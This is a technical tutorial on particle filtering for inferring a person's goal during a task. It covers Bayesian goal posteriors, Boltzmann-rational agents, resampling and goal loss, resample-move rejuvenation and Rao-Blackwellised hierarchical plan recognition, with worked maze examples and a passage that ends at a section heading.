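# Sequential Monte Carlo over partial plans for online goal inference

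## Inferring a goal while it is being pursued, and how a particle filter does it

Online goal inference is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve while they are still pursuing it. For example, a person in a maze might want one of three gems, colored red, yellow and blue. Doors block some of the passages, and the maze contains keys that each open one door. An observer can see the person's moves but doesn't know which gem they want, and after each step must estimate how likely each gem is to be the goal.

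*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) takes several of its test cases from this maze. In one, the person picks up a key that the red gem does not require, which makes red less likely. Some steps later, the person goes back for another key. The blue gem is behind a second door, so the walk now fits blue better than yellow.

Sequential Monte Carlo, or particle filtering, tracks such changes with a modest amount of computation. A program holds a small collection of complete guesses, called particles, about what is hidden. Here, each particle pairs a possible gem with some stretch of the route that the person may have in mind. Each particle also has a weight that measures how well it explains the moves so far compared with the other particles, and the program revises the weights after every move. The tutorial *Elements of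 Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) dates the general technique to the 1990s.

An assistant needs to infer a person's goal before the task is over because help has to fit a particular goal. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, study a robot arm that a person steers by hand while the robot adds its own movements. The arm carries out a weighted average of the two commands, and the robot can only work out its contribution once it has a guess about the task. If the operator is holding a sponge, the useful movement depends on whether the sponge is going to the plate or somewhere else, and a correct guess no longer helps once the plate is clean.

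### States, plans and the language for writing them down

A state is everything that matters about the situation at one moment, including where the person stands, which keys they hold and which doors are open. An action, such as taking a step or turning a key, changes one state into another. A goal is a condition that a state can satisfy, such as the person having the blue gem. A plan is a sequence of actions leading from the present state to one where the goal holds. A partial plan stops before reaching the goal and leaves the remaining actions to be planned later. An observation is what the observer receives at each step, either the state itself or a report of it that may contain errors.

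Planning programs need all this in a form they can process, and many use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues created in 1998 for a planning competition. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes a PDDL task as a set of objects, the relations that can hold between them, the available actions, an initial state and a goal. A state is a list of true facts. Unlocking a door requires the facts that the person has a key and is next to the door. It adds the fact that the door is open and deletes the fact that the person has the key. The rules of the game go in one file and the layout of a particular maze in another, so the same planner can handle a new maze without new code.

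Most planners search through states and need a heuristic to judge which ones look promising. A planning heuristic is a function that estimates the cost of reaching the goal from a given state. On a grid, the obvious choice is the Manhattan distance, which is the number of squares across plus the number up or down, ignoring walls. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, showed how a program can derive a heuristic from the written description of any problem by assuming that actions never delete a fact. In the maze, a key would stay in the hand after opening a door. Finding the lowest-cost solution to even this easier problem is too slow in general, so Bonet and Geffner estimate the cost of each fact in the goal separately and add up the results. The sum can be too high, because one action may help achieve two parts of the goal. The estimate also misses cases where opening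 one door leaves no key for the next.

### Bayes' rule, and the trouble with hidden plans

The observer's question has a standard form. Write $g$ for a goal and $o_{1:t}$ for the observations up to step $t$. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g \mid o_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(g)\,P(o_{1:t} \mid g).$$

The left-hand side is the goal posterior, the probability of each goal given what the observer has seen. $P(g)$ is the prior, the probability before any observation. It can be uniform or reflect knowledge about what people tend to want. For example, *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) sets the prior in proportion to one over the cost of the shortest plan, which makes nearby goals more likely. The sign $\propto$ means that the observer computes the right-hand side for every goal and then divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to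 one.

The difficult term is $P(o_{1:t} \mid g)$, the probability of these observations if $g$ is the goal. A goal does not fix a route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone after the blue gem takes the west corridor 70 per cent of the time and the east corridor 30 per cent of the time. An observer who knew only the commoner route would see a step to the east and rule blue out. The right figure for that step is 0.3, and the observer gets it by going through the possible plans, multiplying the probability of each by the probability that it produces the step, and adding up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write out the whole sum, over hidden states $s$, plans $p$ and actions $a$:

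$$P(g \mid o_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \sum_{s,\,p,\,a}\; \prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} P(p_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_{\tau-1}, g)\; P(a_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_\tau)\; P(s_{\tau+1} \mid s_\tau, a_\tau)\; P(o_{\tau+1} \mid s_{\tau+1}).$$

The factors follow the order of events within a step. The person keeps or revises the plan and takes an action from it, the world changes, and the observer receives a report. The formula is conceptually simple, but its sum has an enormous number of terms. A walker with three choices at each of twenty steps has about 3.5 billion possible action sequences, even before counting errors in the reports.

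### The Boltzmann-rational agent

One way out is to drop the plan from the model. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand each other's actions by something like planning in reverse: they ask which goal would have led a sensible planner to act this way. Work in this line usually describes the person as a Boltzmann-rational agent, who picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. In the version that Ying and colleagues use,

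$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a')\big)}.$$

$Q_g(s,a)$ is minus the cost of reaching goal $g$ from state $s$ if the next action is $a$ and every later action is optimal. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose reaching the gem takes four steps in total if the person goes west first and six if they go east first. With $\beta = 1$ the person goes west 88 per cent of the time, with $\beta = 3$ almost always, and with $\beta = 0$ half the time. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) still uses this rule, except that the action depends on the agent's belief about the state.

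Given the goal and the current state, the formula gives the probability of each action directly, so the observer does not have to sum over hidden plans. If the observer sees the actions without error, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of these probabilities.

Computing $Q_g$ is the slow part. The value of a step depends on everything that could follow it, so the observer must know how the best route to each gem continues after every action the person could have taken, even for gems the person never had in mind. The usual method is value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from those of its neighbours until the values converge. The observer has to finish this for every goal before seeing the first step. The three-gem maze has around 100,000 states, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that on many of their problems standard value iteration often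 had not converged after a million iterations. Ying and colleagues avoid valuing the whole maze by searching only from the states the person actually visits, though the search must still find a best plan for every goal at each of those states.

A second objection is that the formula puts all the error into the choice of single actions, as if a person knew the best route and occasionally slipped. Someone who has planned only a few moves ahead makes different mistakes, and a model of an agent with a limited search budget (a cap on the number of states it examines before it acts) captures these better.

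### Listing every goal

The simplest method of inference is enumeration, which computes the probability of every goal on the list. Suppose the person steps west, and the Boltzmann formula gives that step a probability of 0.12 if the goal is red, 0.88 if it is yellow and 0.5 if it is blue (the numbers are invented). With equal priors, the observer divides each number by their total, 1.5, and gets 8 per cent for red, 59 for yellow and 33 for blue. After the next step, the observer multiplies each goal's probability by the probability of that step under the goal, then divides by the new total. Enumeration uses no random sampling, so it cannot lose a goal by chance.

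The amount of search grows in proportion to the number of goals on the list. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, put it at $G \times B \times T$, for $G$ goals, a search budget of $B$ at each step and $T$ steps. With three gems as the possible goals, a budget of 100 and twenty steps, the total is 6,000 units of search. With 800 goals, about the number of words that a handful of lettered blocks can spell in that paper, the total is 1.6 million.

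With only three gems as possible goals, the observer can enumerate the goals rather than sample them. The particle filter is useful in the maze because of the plans. If the person's planning is partly random and the observer cannot see it, summing over every possible plan is impractical even when there are very few goals. A large number of goals is a second reason to sample.

### One cycle of a particle filter

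The program starts by drawing $N$ particles. For each particle, it picks a goal at random from the prior and sets the particle's weight to $1/N$. Each particle's plan may be empty at this point.

When the person moves, the program extends every particle by one step. If the particle's partial plan already covers that step, the program reads the action from the plan. If not, it first runs the planner to lengthen the plan. This saves computation because the program plans only as far as the observations have reached, rather than computing a full route to each gem at the outset.

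Next comes the weighting. Let $x_t^i$ stand for the hidden contents of particle $i$ at step $t$, and $q$ for the proposal, the distribution from which the program draws the extension. In the general form set out in *State Estimation* (2026), the new weight before normalising is

$$\tilde w_t^i = w_{t-1}^i \; \frac{P(o_t \mid x_t^i)\; P(x_t^i \mid x_{t-1}^i)}{q(x_t^i \mid x_{t-1}^i)}.$$

The fraction corrects for the way the extension came about. A proposal that favours some continuations will produce too many of them, and dividing by $q$ takes the excess back out. If the program simply draws from its own model of the person, $q$ equals the second factor on top, the two cancel, and what remains is

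$$\tilde w_t^i = w_{t-1}^i \; P(o_t \mid x_t^i),$$

the old weight times the probability of the observation. *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering* gives the usual name for this case, the bootstrap filter. The robot arm of Fu and colleagues relies on the same product, with the operator's command in place of the observation. Each of their particles is a different goal with no sampled plan attached, and so, as long as the set of goals stays fixed, their update is enumeration under another name. Fu and colleagues themselves call it functionally identical to the Bayesian updates in earlier work on shared control.

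Normalising divides each weight by the sum of all the weights. The probability that the blue gem is the goal is then the total normalised weight of the particles that have it as their goal.

Left to run like this, the collection soon goes bad. Weights are products, and products drift apart, until one particle holds nearly everything and the rest are dead freight. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* shows this degeneracy happening to five particles within six steps of a simple numerical example. To measure it, programs track the effective sample size,

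$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_t^i)^2},$$

which equals $N$ when all weights are the same and 1 when a single particle has all the weight.

Resampling fixes this. The program replaces the particles with $N$ copies drawn in proportion to their weights, which duplicates good guesses and tends to remove bad ones, and then sets every weight back to $1/N$. A common method, systematic resampling, lays the weights end to end along a line of length one, picks a random starting point within the first $1/N$, and moves along in jumps of $1/N$, copying the particle whose weight it lands on each time. In the tutorial's example with ten particles and forty steps, a filter with resampling produced far more probable guesses than one without it, with an average log-probability of −2.77 per step against −9.86.

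Resampling adds randomness because the number of copies of each particle only roughly matches its weight. Programs therefore tend to resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. A common threshold is half of $N$; Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a quarter of $N$ in the maze study.

As the number of particles $N$ goes to infinity, the weighted collection converges to the exact posterior, and the typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. This is reassuring with a million particles but gives little information about the error with six.

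### Two steps by hand

Six particles are enough to show how the filter works, though. All the numbers in this example are invented. The person stands at a junction with corridors to the north, east and west. An alcove off the west corridor contains a key, and the corridor continues past the alcove to its far end. A camera reports which of these five places the person is in. It is right with probability 0.8 and names each of the other four with probability 0.05. The program begins with two particles for each gem, plans one step at a time, and resamples if the effective sample size drops below three.

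The camera reports the person in the west corridor, and at the next step in the alcove.

| Particle | Goal | Planned first step | Weight after step 1 | Planned second step | Weight after step 2 | Copies after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | North | 0.015 | On to the north | 0.002 | 0 |
| 2 | Red | West | 0.242 | Far end | 0.029 | 0 |
| 3 | Yellow | West | 0.242 | Alcove | 0.469 | 3 |
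| 4 | Yellow | West | 0.242 | Far end | 0.029 | 0 |
| 5 | Blue | West | 0.242 | Alcove | 0.469 | 3 |
| 6 | Blue | East | 0.015 | On to the east | 0.002 | 0 |

At the first step the plans in particles 2 to 5 led west, so the program multiplies their weights by 0.8 and those of the other two by 0.05. After normalising, yellow has 48 per cent of the weight and red and blue have 26 per cent each. Part of yellow's lead is luck, because both yellow particles happened to draw a plan that goes west, while only one of the blue ones did. With two particles per gem, the program can only estimate the chance of a westward plan as 0, 0.5 or 1. The effective sample size is 4.2, and the program continues without resampling.

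Every plan has now run out, so the program extends all six. Particle 2 continues to the far end, because someone who wants the red gem doesn't need the key. One yellow particle and one blue particle turn into the alcove. Once the camera shows the person there, those two hold 94 per cent of the weight. The total weight for each gem is 50 per cent for yellow, 47 for blue and 3 for red.

The effective sample size has dropped to 2.3, so the program resamples. With a starting point halfway along the first sixth of the line, it selects particle 3 three times and particle 5 three times. All weights return to one sixth, and the effective sample size returns to six. That figure overstates the variety in the collection, which contains only two distinct guesses, with three copies of each. *How to avoid the curse of dimensionality* (2017) warns that the measure equals $N$ after resampling, however few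 distinct particles are left.

The probability of red has gone from 3 per cent to zero. Later updates only reweight existing particles, and none of them has red as its goal. If the person picked up the key by mistake and then heads for the red gem, the program will keep dividing the probability between yellow and blue until the person picks up the red gem, unless it also makes random changes to its particles, a step called rejuvenation.

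## Why particles lose the true goal, and how rejuvenation restores it

The program in the six-particle example lost the red gem because it chooses each particle's goal only once, at the start. It draws a new position for every particle at every step, because the person keeps moving, so three copies of one particle can soon be in three different corridors but still have the same goal.

Fearnhead and Künsch (2017), in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation*, describe the same contrast for filters in general. If the hidden state changes with enough randomness, a collection of particles that has lost its variety soon regains it. If part of the state never changes, the filter's error grows with the length of the record, and the number of particles may have to grow exponentially with that length to compensate. According to *The Extended Parameter Filter* (2013), resampling eventually removes all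 but one of the sets of values that the program drew at the start, and the remaining set is very unlikely to be correct. With only three gems to choose from, the last remaining goal may well be the right one, but the program will give it a probability of 100 per cent however weak the evidence was.

A goal can disappear even when there is no evidence against it. Suppose thirty particles are split evenly over the three gems, every observation is equally probable under all of them, and the program resamples after each step by drawing thirty particles independently. By chance, some goals get more copies than others, and the imbalances build up. Gene variants disappear from small populations in the same way, and a standard approximation from population genetics predicts that only one gem will be left after about fifty steps on average. *A review of sequential Monte Carlo methods for real-time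 disease modeling* (2024) gives this loss of variety as the reason to resample only when the effective sample size is low.

### Uneven weights, repeated guesses and a shared past

Authors use "degeneracy" and "impoverishment" for several different problems, and a cure for one can make another worse.

One problem is that weight concentrates on a few particles, which resampling fixes. Doucet and Johansen (2008), in *A Tutorial on Particle Filtering and Smoothing*, ran 1,000 particles without resampling on a simulated series of price fluctuations. By the tenth step only a few tens of particles had significant weight, and by the fiftieth a single particle dominated. In a simple example with 1,000 steps, they calculate that a filter without resampling would need about 2 × 10²³ particles to match the accuracy of a filter with resampling and about 10,000 particles. They add that the example favors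 resampling because its steps are independent of each other.

Resampling creates another problem, already visible in the six-particle example. It replaces distinct guesses with copies, and, as Chopin (2002) points out in *A sequential particle filter method for static models*, the even weights hide this loss. The filter in *Parameter Learning and Change Detection Using a Particle Filter With Accelerated Adaptation* (2018) estimated a fixed quantity and resampled regularly, yet at one point its whole estimated distribution consisted of four distinct values.

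The last problem is that after enough rounds of resampling, every particle descends from the same early ancestor and shares its early history. When Doucet and Johansen added resampling to their price example, the filter estimated the current level of fluctuation well, but after 500 steps its estimates of the early levels were unreliable. Someone tracking an aircraft can usually ignore this, because the aircraft's position an hour ago is little help in estimating its position now. But the program draws the goal at the beginning and the goal matters until the end, so once all the particles share one ancestor, they are also left with a single goal.

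### Thirty particles on a garden path

A garden path is a sequence of actions whose beginning suggests the wrong goal. Suppose the person wants the blue gem but at first seems to be walking to the yellow one. There are thirty particles, ten each for the yellow, blue and red gems. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each observation has the same probability under all particles with the same goal. Each of the first four observations has probability 0.8 if the goal is yellow, 0.3 if it is blue and 0.1 if it is red.

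After four observations the three likelihoods are $0.8^4 = 0.4096$, $0.3^4 = 0.0081$ and $0.1^4 = 0.0001$. Dividing by their total gives a posterior of about 0.980 for yellow, 0.019 for blue and 0.0002 for red. The filter is exactly right up to this point, and the ten blue particles have a total weight of 0.019.

Now the program resamples by drawing thirty particles independently. Each draw misses blue with probability 0.981, so the chance that all thirty miss is

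$$(1 - 0.0194)^{30} \approx 0.56.$$

More often than not, the true goal disappears, because the collection of particles can only represent probabilities in steps of one thirtieth (0.033), and the goal's probability of 0.019 is smaller than one step.

Then the person turns back and picks up a key that only the blue gem requires. Suppose this is 100 times more probable under blue than under either of the others. The exact posterior for blue becomes

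$$\frac{100 \times 0.0081}{100 \times 0.0081 + 0.4096 + 0.0001} \approx 0.66.$$

If a filter has no blue particles left, blue's probability stays at zero. The remaining particles are almost certainly all yellow, and they all fit the new observation equally badly. Because weights are relative, they stay equal, and the effective sample size is at its maximum of thirty. Doucet and Johansen warn that even weights are no evidence that a filter is working, because every particle may be in the wrong place.

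### Would another way of resampling have kept blue?

Independent drawing, or multinomial resampling, is the crudest of the common methods. Residual resampling first gives each particle its expected number of copies, rounded down, and then fills the remaining places at random. In the example, each yellow particle has an expected 2.94 copies, so it is guaranteed two, and ten places remain to be drawn. Stratified resampling is similar to the systematic method in the six-particle example, but it picks a separate random point in each of thirty equal stretches of the line of weights instead of making equal jumps along it.

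*Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering* proves that the residual and stratified methods never add more random error than independent drawing. The table gives the probability that each method removes every blue particle in the example. That probability depends on whether the program stores the particles grouped by goal or in a repeating yellow, blue, red order.

| Method | Grouped by goal | Alternating |
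|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Residual | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Stratified | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Systematic | 0.42 | 0.94 |

The 0.94 arises because each group of yellow, blue and red takes up exactly three jumps on the line, so the jumps land on the same part of every group. They either miss all ten blue particles or, 6 per cent of the time, hit all ten and give blue a third of the weight. *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering* uses a similar alternating pattern to show that systematic resampling can be worse than independent drawing, and that more particles do not help in such a case. It describes the pattern as rare, and shuffling the particles first removes the problem. *On resampling schemes for particle filters with weakly informative observations* (2022) puts particles with above-average weights in one group and the rest in another, which its experiments suggest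 can be preferable. In the example, this separates yellow from blue and red and lowers the 0.94 to 0.42.

No fair method can do better than that. On average, a fair method gives each particle copies in proportion to its weight, so blue gets 30 × 0.0194, or 0.58 copies. Copies come in whole numbers, so blue can survive at most 58 per cent of the time.

The timing of resampling makes a much bigger difference. Over the four observations, the effective sample size falls from 30 to 19.5, 13.1, 11.1 and 10.4. A program that resamples when it drops below half the number of particles would have done so after the second observation, when blue still had 12 per cent of the weight and the risk of losing every blue particle was only 2 per cent. Three or four blue particles would typically have survived. The next two observations would have lowered their weights without triggering another round of resampling,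 and after the key, blue's share of the weight would have been between 0.61 and 0.68.

The program would not have resampled at all if the threshold had been a quarter of the particles, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set it in the maze. Even if yellow had all the weight, its ten equally weighted particles would give an effective sample size of ten, which is above the threshold of 7.5 for 30 particles. All the blue particles would still be there when the person turned back.

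This protection requires particles with the same goal to have equal weights, but in a real filter their weights differ because their plans differ. If half the yellow particles had a plan that missed a turn, the effective sample size would be about 5, and the program would resample just when blue looked worst. Adding goals also weakens the protection. With five goals, by the same reasoning, the minimum effective sample size is a fifth of the particles, which is below the threshold.

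### Resample, then move

A more dependable remedy is to let particles change their goals. In *Following a moving target*, Gilks and Berzuini (2001) combined the particle filter with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), an older family of methods that explores a distribution by making a long series of random changes to a guess. Their method, which later authors call resample-move, weights the particles, resamples them, and then rejuvenates them by trying a random change on each one.

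The changes can't be arbitrary, or they would replace the posterior with something else. The usual safeguard is the Metropolis-Hastings rule. Let $x$ be everything hidden in a particle, including its goal and its plans so far, and let $\pi(x)$ be its posterior probability given all the observations. The program draws an alternative $x'$ from a proposal $q(x' \mid x)$ and accepts it with probability

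$$\alpha(x, x') = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(x')\, q(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\, q(x' \mid x)}\right).$$

If the program rejects the alternative, the particle stays unchanged. The program only needs $\pi$ up to a constant factor, because the posterior's normalising constant cancels in the ratio. The two $q$ terms correct for some guesses being proposed more often than others.

To see why this leaves the posterior unchanged, suppose that the particles already follow it. The share of particles that change from $x$ to $x'$ is the share at $x$, times the probability of proposing $x'$, times the probability of accepting it:

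$$\pi(x)\, q(x' \mid x)\, \alpha(x, x') = \min\big(\pi(x)\, q(x' \mid x),\; \pi(x')\, q(x \mid x')\big).$$

Swapping $x$ and $x'$ doesn't alter the right-hand side, so the share of particles that move from $x'$ to $x$ equals the share that move from $x$ to $x'$. Individual particles therefore move without changing the proportions.

The garden path gives a numerical check. Suppose 1,000 particles follow the posterior after four observations, so about 980 are yellow and 19 are blue, and the program proposes one of the other two gems at random for each particle. For a yellow particle, it proposes blue half the time and accepts with probability 0.0081/0.4096, or about 2 per cent, so on average 9.7 yellow particles turn blue. For a blue particle, it proposes yellow half the time and always accepts, so on average 9.7 blue particles turn yellow.

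The filter that lost blue has thirty yellow particles left. After the person picks up the key, the ratio for a change from yellow to blue is 0.81/0.4096, which is above 1, so every such proposal is accepted. One round of moves turns about half the particles blue, a second brings the blue share to 0.62, and a third brings it to 0.65, close to the correct 0.66. A single round may not be enough, but Doucet and Johansen note that a move of this kind can bring a particle's distribution closer to the posterior and never takes it further away.

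It is also better to resample before the MCMC move than after it. Del Moral, Doucet and Jasra extended these methods in *Sequential Monte Carlo samplers* (2006) to any sequence of distributions over the same set of possibilities, such as the posterior over three gems after each new observation. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Bayesian Computation* (2007), they show that with MCMC moves, a particle's weight depends only on what the particle held before the move. For a fixed goal with no hidden plan, the weight is the probability of the newest observation under the old goal. Moving before resampling would therefore duplicate or delete the new guesses according to how good the old ones were. Resampling first avoids this and leaves more distinct particles.

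### When to move, and what to propose

Many programs rejuvenate only when they resample, and resample only when the effective sample size is low. When the thirty yellow particles have equal weights, the effective sample size is high, so the program does neither, and no particle can switch to blue. The particles' plans usually differ enough to make the weights unequal and trigger both steps, but this isn't guaranteed.

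Chopin proposes a better measure of variety, in which the program merges identical particles, adds up their weights and then checks how uneven the weights are. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024), which learns people's preferences from rankings, repeats its moves until more than half of the particles are distinct or it reaches a limit. For goal inference, the program should apply either check to the goals separately, because thirty different routes to the yellow gem would count as thirty distinct particles.

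A high acceptance rate can also mislead. Chopin observes that a program can get nearly every proposal accepted by making tiny changes, which turns identical copies into almost identical ones. In the maze, a program that only revised the last step of each plan might accept most of its proposals and never reconsider a goal. Chopin recommends proposals that depend little on the particle's current values, and draws them from a bell curve fitted to the whole collection. This works for numerical quantities because a bell curve gives some probability to every value. A list of goals fitted to the surviving particles would give blue a probability of zero, because none of them has blue as its goal, so the program needs another source of proposals. It can use the prior or, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do, favour goals that seem close to the person's current position.

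Changing the goal also means changing the plan, since a route to the yellow gem is seldom a good route to the blue one. The simplest approach is to draw a new goal $g'$ from a fixed distribution $Q$ and then draw new plans from the model of someone who wants $g'$. The probability of the plans appears in both $\pi$ and $q$ and cancels, which leaves

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{P(g')\, Q(g)\, P(o_{1:t} \mid x')}{P(g)\, Q(g')\, P(o_{1:t} \mid x)}\right).$$

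The new plans have to fit what the person has already done. Suppose the person has passed ten junctions, and someone after the blue gem would choose between two equally good corridors at each. A fresh set of plans then matches the actual route with probability 1 in 1,024. With the camera from the six-particle example, each place where the new route differs from the camera's report divides the ratio by 16 (0.8 over 0.05). The program can therefore easily reject the right goal because it was proposed with the wrong route. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add a second kind of move that revises only the plans.

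*SMC2* instead handles the same difficulty by giving each guess about the fixed quantity its own particle filter for the part that changes. In the maze, this would mean judging a proposed goal by a collection of routes, whose weights are used to estimate how probable the observations are under that goal. The estimate is right on average, which is enough for the method to target the correct posterior. Running a filter for every particle adds computation.

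### Why each move costs more than the last

The ordinary weighting step looks only at the newest observation. A move that changes the goal must look at all of them, because $P(o_{1:t} \mid x')$ asks how well the new goal explains the entire walk. After ten steps that means ten probabilities, and after a hundred steps, a hundred. If the program tries one move per particle at every step, the total over $T$ steps is

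$$1 + 2 + \cdots + T = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

For thirty particles and a hundred steps, this comes to 151,500 probabilities, compared with 3,000 for weighting alone. The count excludes planning, which is often slower than scoring, and a new goal needs a new plan for every stretch of the walk.

Chopin calls the move the most demanding step of the algorithm and reduces the computation by moving less often. As the record grows, each new observation usually shifts the posterior less, so the program can take in more observations between moves. If it moves after 10, 20, 40 and 80 observations, it scores 150 observations per particle in total, less than twice the length of the record. This saving relies on the posterior settling down, but on a garden path a single late action can overturn the conclusion drawn from all the earlier ones.

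*Online Bayesian Inference for a Dirichlet Process Mixture of Binary Logit Models* (2026) describes a newer method that sorts observations into groups and, at each rejuvenation, updates the hidden variables of only a random fraction of the observations. The amount of computation still grows with the number of observations, but more slowly. Partial updates are possible because each observation has its own hidden variables. A program could similarly revise stretches of a plan, but the goal affects the probability of every step, and the program can't change it for only some of them.

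Doucet and Johansen keep the amount of computation constant by revising only the last $L$ steps. These moves leave the posterior invariant and can repair a plan that recently went wrong, but they can't recover a lost goal because the program samples the goal before those steps.

### Adding noise, or forgetting

Two cheaper remedies avoid rereading the whole record by giving up the exact posterior.

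One option is to add random noise to the hidden value at each step, without an acceptance test. Fearnhead and Künsch trace this to work by Liu and West in 2001 and explain that it smooths the collection of particles before the next step. For a numerical quantity, a little noise produces values close to the old ones. Goals have no close values, so noise makes each particle occasionally switch to another gem. If each particle switches with probability 0.05 between observations, blue can always return, but the filter now models a person who changes goals one time in twenty, and evidence from early steps counts for less. With unlimited particles, the probability of blue after the person picks up the key would be 0.86 instead of 0.66.

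The other remedy is to discard old observations and score a proposed goal only on recent ones, so that the computation per move stops growing. Doucet and Johansen describe a related shortcut for estimating past states, which ignores observations that arrive more than a set number of steps after the state being estimated. They report good results with 20 to 50 steps on various models, provided that the distant past has little bearing on the present. A fixed goal violates that condition, since the first step and the last are both evidence about it. If the program in the example discarded the first four observations, it would give blue a probability of 0.98, because those observations contain all the evidence for yellow.

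## Computing part of the answer exactly: plan hierarchies and unknown destinations

A program can also avoid losing the true goal by not sampling goals at all. In the six-particle example, each particle had one gem as its goal, so the red gem disappeared along with its last particle. If each particle instead contained a possible route and the probability of each gem given that route, resampling could remove routes but not gems.

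In Rao-Blackwellisation, the program samples some of the hidden variables and computes the rest exactly for each particle. Bui, Venkatesh and West (2002) used it in *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* to infer people's destinations in a building from the reports of several cameras.

### Why fewer particles are enough

Let $r$ stand for the part that the program samples, $z$ for the part it computes exactly, and $f(r,z)$ for the quantity it wants to average. To estimate the probability of the blue gem, $f$ is 1 if the goal is blue and 0 otherwise. The law of total variance splits the variation in $f$ into two parts:

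$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r,z)] = \mathrm{Var}\big[E[f(r,z) \mid r]\big] + E\big[\mathrm{Var}[f(r,z) \mid r]\big].$$

Let $r$ be the route and $z$ the goal. If we sample both, the variance of the estimate comes from the variance between routes plus the average variance that remains given the route. Sampling only the route and averaging over the goals exactly removes the second term.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty camera leaves the program giving equal probability to the person having gone west or east. Blue has a probability of 0.6 after west and 0.4 after east, so its overall probability is 0.5. A program that samples both corridor and goal records a 1 for each particle whose goal is blue and a 0 for the others, and these values have a variance of 0.25. A program that samples only the corridor records 0.6 or 0.4, with a variance of 0.01. The difference of 0.24 is the variance within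 each corridor (0.6 × 0.4). The variance of an average over $N$ independent particles is these variances divided by $N$, so four particles with exact goal probabilities give as precise an estimate as 100 particles with sampled goals.

How much the exact step helps depends on what the program samples. If going west meant blue for certain and going east ruled it out, all the variation would be between routes and the exact step would not help. The argument also assumes equally weighted particles. For weighted particles, Bui and colleagues note that the advantage generally holds as the number of particles tends to infinity. Each particle takes longer to update, so the method is only worthwhile if the exact part is quick to compute.

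### Policies that call other policies

According to Bui and colleagues, Kautz and Allen's founding work on plan recognition in 1986 provided a way to list the plans that might explain someone's actions, but no way to determine which was more probable. Later methods added probabilities, but most assumed that the observer sees each action directly and accurately, whereas a camera gives only a rough position.

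Bui and colleagues describe a person's behaviour with policies rather than plans. A policy gives the probability of each possible choice in every state where it applies. It also has a set of states in which it can end and a probability of ending in each. Policies at the bottom of the hierarchy select single steps. A higher-level policy selects a policy from the level below, which runs until it ends. The higher-level policy then either ends too or selects again.

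Their test building has eight rooms, each a grid of five by five cells, and four entrances. A central door connects the north wing to the south wing. The top level has four policies, one for leaving the building by each entrance. These choose among wing policies, three per wing, for leaving by a particular exit. The wing policies choose among room policies, four per room, for leaving by a particular door, and the room policies choose steps.

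At any moment the person is following one policy at each level. Together these policies form a partial plan, which specifies the next door, the next wing exit and the final way out. The person chooses the doors in between later.

The hierarchy also handles mistakes and replanning. A room policy ends when the person leaves the room, even through the wrong door. The wing policy then selects a new room policy from the person's new location, just as it does after a correct exit. The program can also follow someone who wanders, because the method doesn't assume that people take good routes. Its probabilities describe what people tend to do and are not derived from costs or values.

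The method's full name is the Abstract Hidden Markov Model. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of states that an observer cannot see directly, where each state depends only on the one before. "Abstract" refers to the upper levels of policies.

### What the program samples and what it computes

Each particle contains a sampled history of the person's position and of the highest level at which a policy has just ended. The program computes everything else exactly, from the current step up to the intended way out of the building.

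A theorem about the hierarchy makes this possible. Given the policy in force at some level, and when and where it began, the policies above it give no further information about the policies below it or about the person's position. For example, when someone is crossing a room towards its east door, the building exit they intend to use influenced their choice of that door when they came in, but their steps since then depend only on that door. If the time and place of entry were unknown, the exit would give information about the person's position, because people heading for different exits tend to enter by different doors and so would now be at different points in the room.

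With the history fixed, the probabilities form a chain in which each level is linked only to the levels directly above and below it. With ten levels and four possible policies at each, a table of every combination would have 4¹⁰ entries, or about a million. The chain needs only 148 numbers, with four probabilities for one level and a table of sixteen for each of the nine links.

When a camera report arrives, the program updates each particle in the following order:

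1. It uses the chain to predict the next position and multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the report under that prediction.
2. It draws the new position from the prediction and the report combined, so that it wastes few particles on places the report makes unlikely.
3. It draws which policies have just ended. In a building divided into rooms and wings, the position settles this, because crossing a doorway ends the room policy.
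4. It revises the probabilities in the chain by Bayes' rule.
5. For every level where a policy has ended, it fills in the probabilities of the next policy.

The overall probability of an exit is the weighted average of its probabilities in the individual particles.

An update changes the chain only up to just above the highest level at which a policy has ended. Bui and colleagues assume that the chance of a policy ending falls exponentially with its level, much as people change wings less often than rooms. Under this assumption, the average work per particle for an update stays constant however many levels there are. Computing the probability of a top-level policy requires going through the whole chain, so with $N$ particles and $K$ levels it takes work proportional to $N \times K$. An ordinary particle filter also needs work proportional to $N \times K$, but it samples a policy at every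 level and tends to become less accurate as levels are added.

Resampling can't remove an exit outright, because every particle has a probability for each exit that is possible given its history. But a milder form of the problem in the last section remains. Each particle's probabilities depend on its sampled history, and after enough resampling all the particles share the same early history. If that history has the person leaving a room by the wrong door, every particle's exit probabilities reflect the same false evidence.

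### The simulated building and the six cameras

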